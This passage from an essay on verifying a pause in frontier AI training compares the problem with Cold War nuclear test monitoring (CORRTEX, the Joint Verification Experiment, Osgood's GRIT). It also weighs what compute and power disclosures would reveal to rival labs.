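CORRTEX uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. In Nevada it reportedly measured 155–163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported a seismic estimate of 140. American officials insisted the explosion was legal. The difference was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, but the United States had treated similar uncertainty as evidence of Soviet cheating.

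The new protocol allowed each country to measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons with CORRTEX-type cables or with seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

Amodo cites the experiment as a model for verifying AI development. It is a good model for checking a lab's declared work by replaying it, but a poor one for proving that a lab is not training in secret, because a verifier can use CORRTEX only when the other side announces a test and allows drilling beside the bomb.

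### How much the openness caused

The clearest effect was on monitoring. An American university consortium saw that the Soviets would now accept foreign stations and negotiated a larger network, which began in 1988. The project probably also won some votes for the House measure, which came to a vote only a month after the seismologists reached Kazakhstan. NRDC reported that several important moderates saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed, though NRDC had an obvious interest in taking credit, and Paine had been working on the measure before the project began.

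Accounts of the Joint Verification Experiment differ. In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) conclude that the seismologists' success broke a deadlock in the negotiations. In a September 1988 statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House instead called the process an American initiative and CORRTEX "our preferred method".

Van der Vink and Paine see the experiment largely as a diversion. They say the administration promoted CORRTEX partly because it could not verify a complete ban, and that Soviet negotiators went along with the experiment because the moratorium had failed and they did not want to endanger other arms agreements. The visa conditions of 1986 support this reading, since they show the administration was already promoting CORRTEX before the seismologists had many results. But Paine had worked for a test ban, so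 he is not a neutral witness.

*The paradox of state strength* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds that an international community of disarmament advocates influenced Soviet policy on testing. This fits Velikhov's account that the presence of foreign scientists made it harder for Soviet hardliners to stop the project. Inviting outsiders into an AI lab could similarly strengthen employees who want the lab to keep its promise.

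The openness is much harder to credit with the end of testing. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, and the protests that followed helped close Semipalatinsk. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990. Congress forced a halt to American testing in October 1992, more than five years after the moratorium ended and after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Starting with small concessions

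In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood had set out a theory of unilateral steps, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule in a way the other can check, and invites a response. If the other side reciprocates, the first takes a slightly larger risk. If not, it tries another small step without giving up its ability to defend itself.

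Some Soviet initiatives fit the theory. Khrushchev halted Soviet nuclear testing in 1958, and President Eisenhower halted US testing five months later. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 5,000 tanks and other equipment in Eastern Europe. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say this prepared the way for a 1990 treaty with much larger cuts.

The moratorium of 1985 fits Osgood's approach less well because the United States could not respond with a small step. To match it, the Reagan administration would have had to stop testing new weapons, which it thought the country needed. Osgood's approach would favour a first step that a rival lab could copy within days, such as the deposit of log fingerprints described earlier. If the rival refused, the first lab would learn something about its willingness to cooperate while giving up very little.

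### Why openness can prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a country might refuse inspections even when it has nothing to hide. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where permitted forces are weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s partly because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow its government.

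Their model has two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Leaving out a factor that discounts future gains, the first requirement is

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it. S is the benefit of the agreement, G is how much better successful cheating is than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 4 and k is 0.4. The detection rate τ must then be at least 25% if G is 10, and at least about 88% if G is 20.

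If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the gain from cheating, G, would be very large, and rivals would demand highly intrusive checks. If they need more monitoring than the lab can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat.

The Kazakh stations worked partly because seismometers 180 kilometres away exposed few secrets. A data centre is harder to monitor without exposing secrets because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work. Daley warns that this can start a cycle in which a monitored party that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and critics use that doubt to demand more access. Daley wants monitors that keep findings about compliance separate from everything else they collect, and that let the monitored party check what information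 leaves the building.

### What a lab could open first

A lab that opens its most revealing records and machines first has little left to offer its rivals in exchange for a response.

| What the lab opens | What a rival learns about the pause | What else it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of daily logs | Little at first, but the lab cannot rewrite the logs later | Almost nothing |
| Power use of a switched-off cluster | Whether that cluster is idle | How much capacity the lab can spare |
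| Chip totals, through an auditor | How much computing the lab must explain | Future capacity, if the auditor leaks it |
| Detailed power or network readings | Whether the work resembles training | Serving costs and the pace of experiments |

Detailed readings would reveal the most if they continued after the pause. Suppose that a rival sees from the power curve that the example run completes one training step every ten seconds. At the lower hardware estimate, 440 racks do 1.27 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or 1.27 × 10^21 per step. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives

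tokens per step = 1.27 × 10^21 / (6 × 4 × 10^12) ≈ 53 million

A rival that had already guessed the model's size could therefore work out how much text the lab used in each training step, which is part of its training method. There would be no such rhythm to measure during a pause in pre-training. A competitor could still learn from the readings how much electricity the lab needs to serve its customers, and use that to estimate the lab's profit margins.

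### Rivals that believe the evidence and keep racing

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to a test ban was American unwillingness to stop developing weapons, and that better verification would not have changed that. Proof that a competitor has paused could even encourage a lab to speed up, because the lab could gain ground without fearing a surprise.

*America First*, by mtslive, suggests that the United States might slow AI development alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the American lead far from guaranteed, at least in tests and safeguards, and notes that Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to create more time for safety work together. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians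 Are* argues that fairly simple inspections would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

Even if mtslive is right about the country, a single lab is in a weaker position, because another American company would probably take the lead during a long pause.

Whether an offer should have conditions depends on what the rival wants. The table shows how three kinds of rival might rank the outcomes, using invented scores that are higher for outcomes the rival prefers.

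| Rival | Both pause | Only the rival trains | Both train | Response to an unconditional pause | Response to "we will pause if you do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains mainly out of fear | 2 | 1 | 0 | Pauses | Pauses |
| Wants the lead but fears a race | 2 | 3 | 0 | Trains | Pauses |
| Wants to train in any case | 0 | 3 | 2 | Trains | Trains |

A conditional offer works better with the second kind of rival because it removes the option of training alone. But each side must be able to check the other, or this rival would accept the offer and train in secret. The Reagan administration behaved like the third kind, which may be why Gorbachev's offer of a permanent halt failed.

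An unconditional pause also requires no negotiation, and it gives outsiders a chance to test their instruments on a real case. A lab acting alone would largely avoid the questions under competition law that competing companies may face if they agree to pause together.

A lab could combine the two kinds of offer by pausing briefly and allowing monitoring without conditions, then extending the pause only if a rival accepted the same checks. Gorbachev did much the same, but the seismic stations were set up so late that the United States had little evidence from monitoring before most of the extensions. A lab planning a six-week pause would need its instruments working on the first day.
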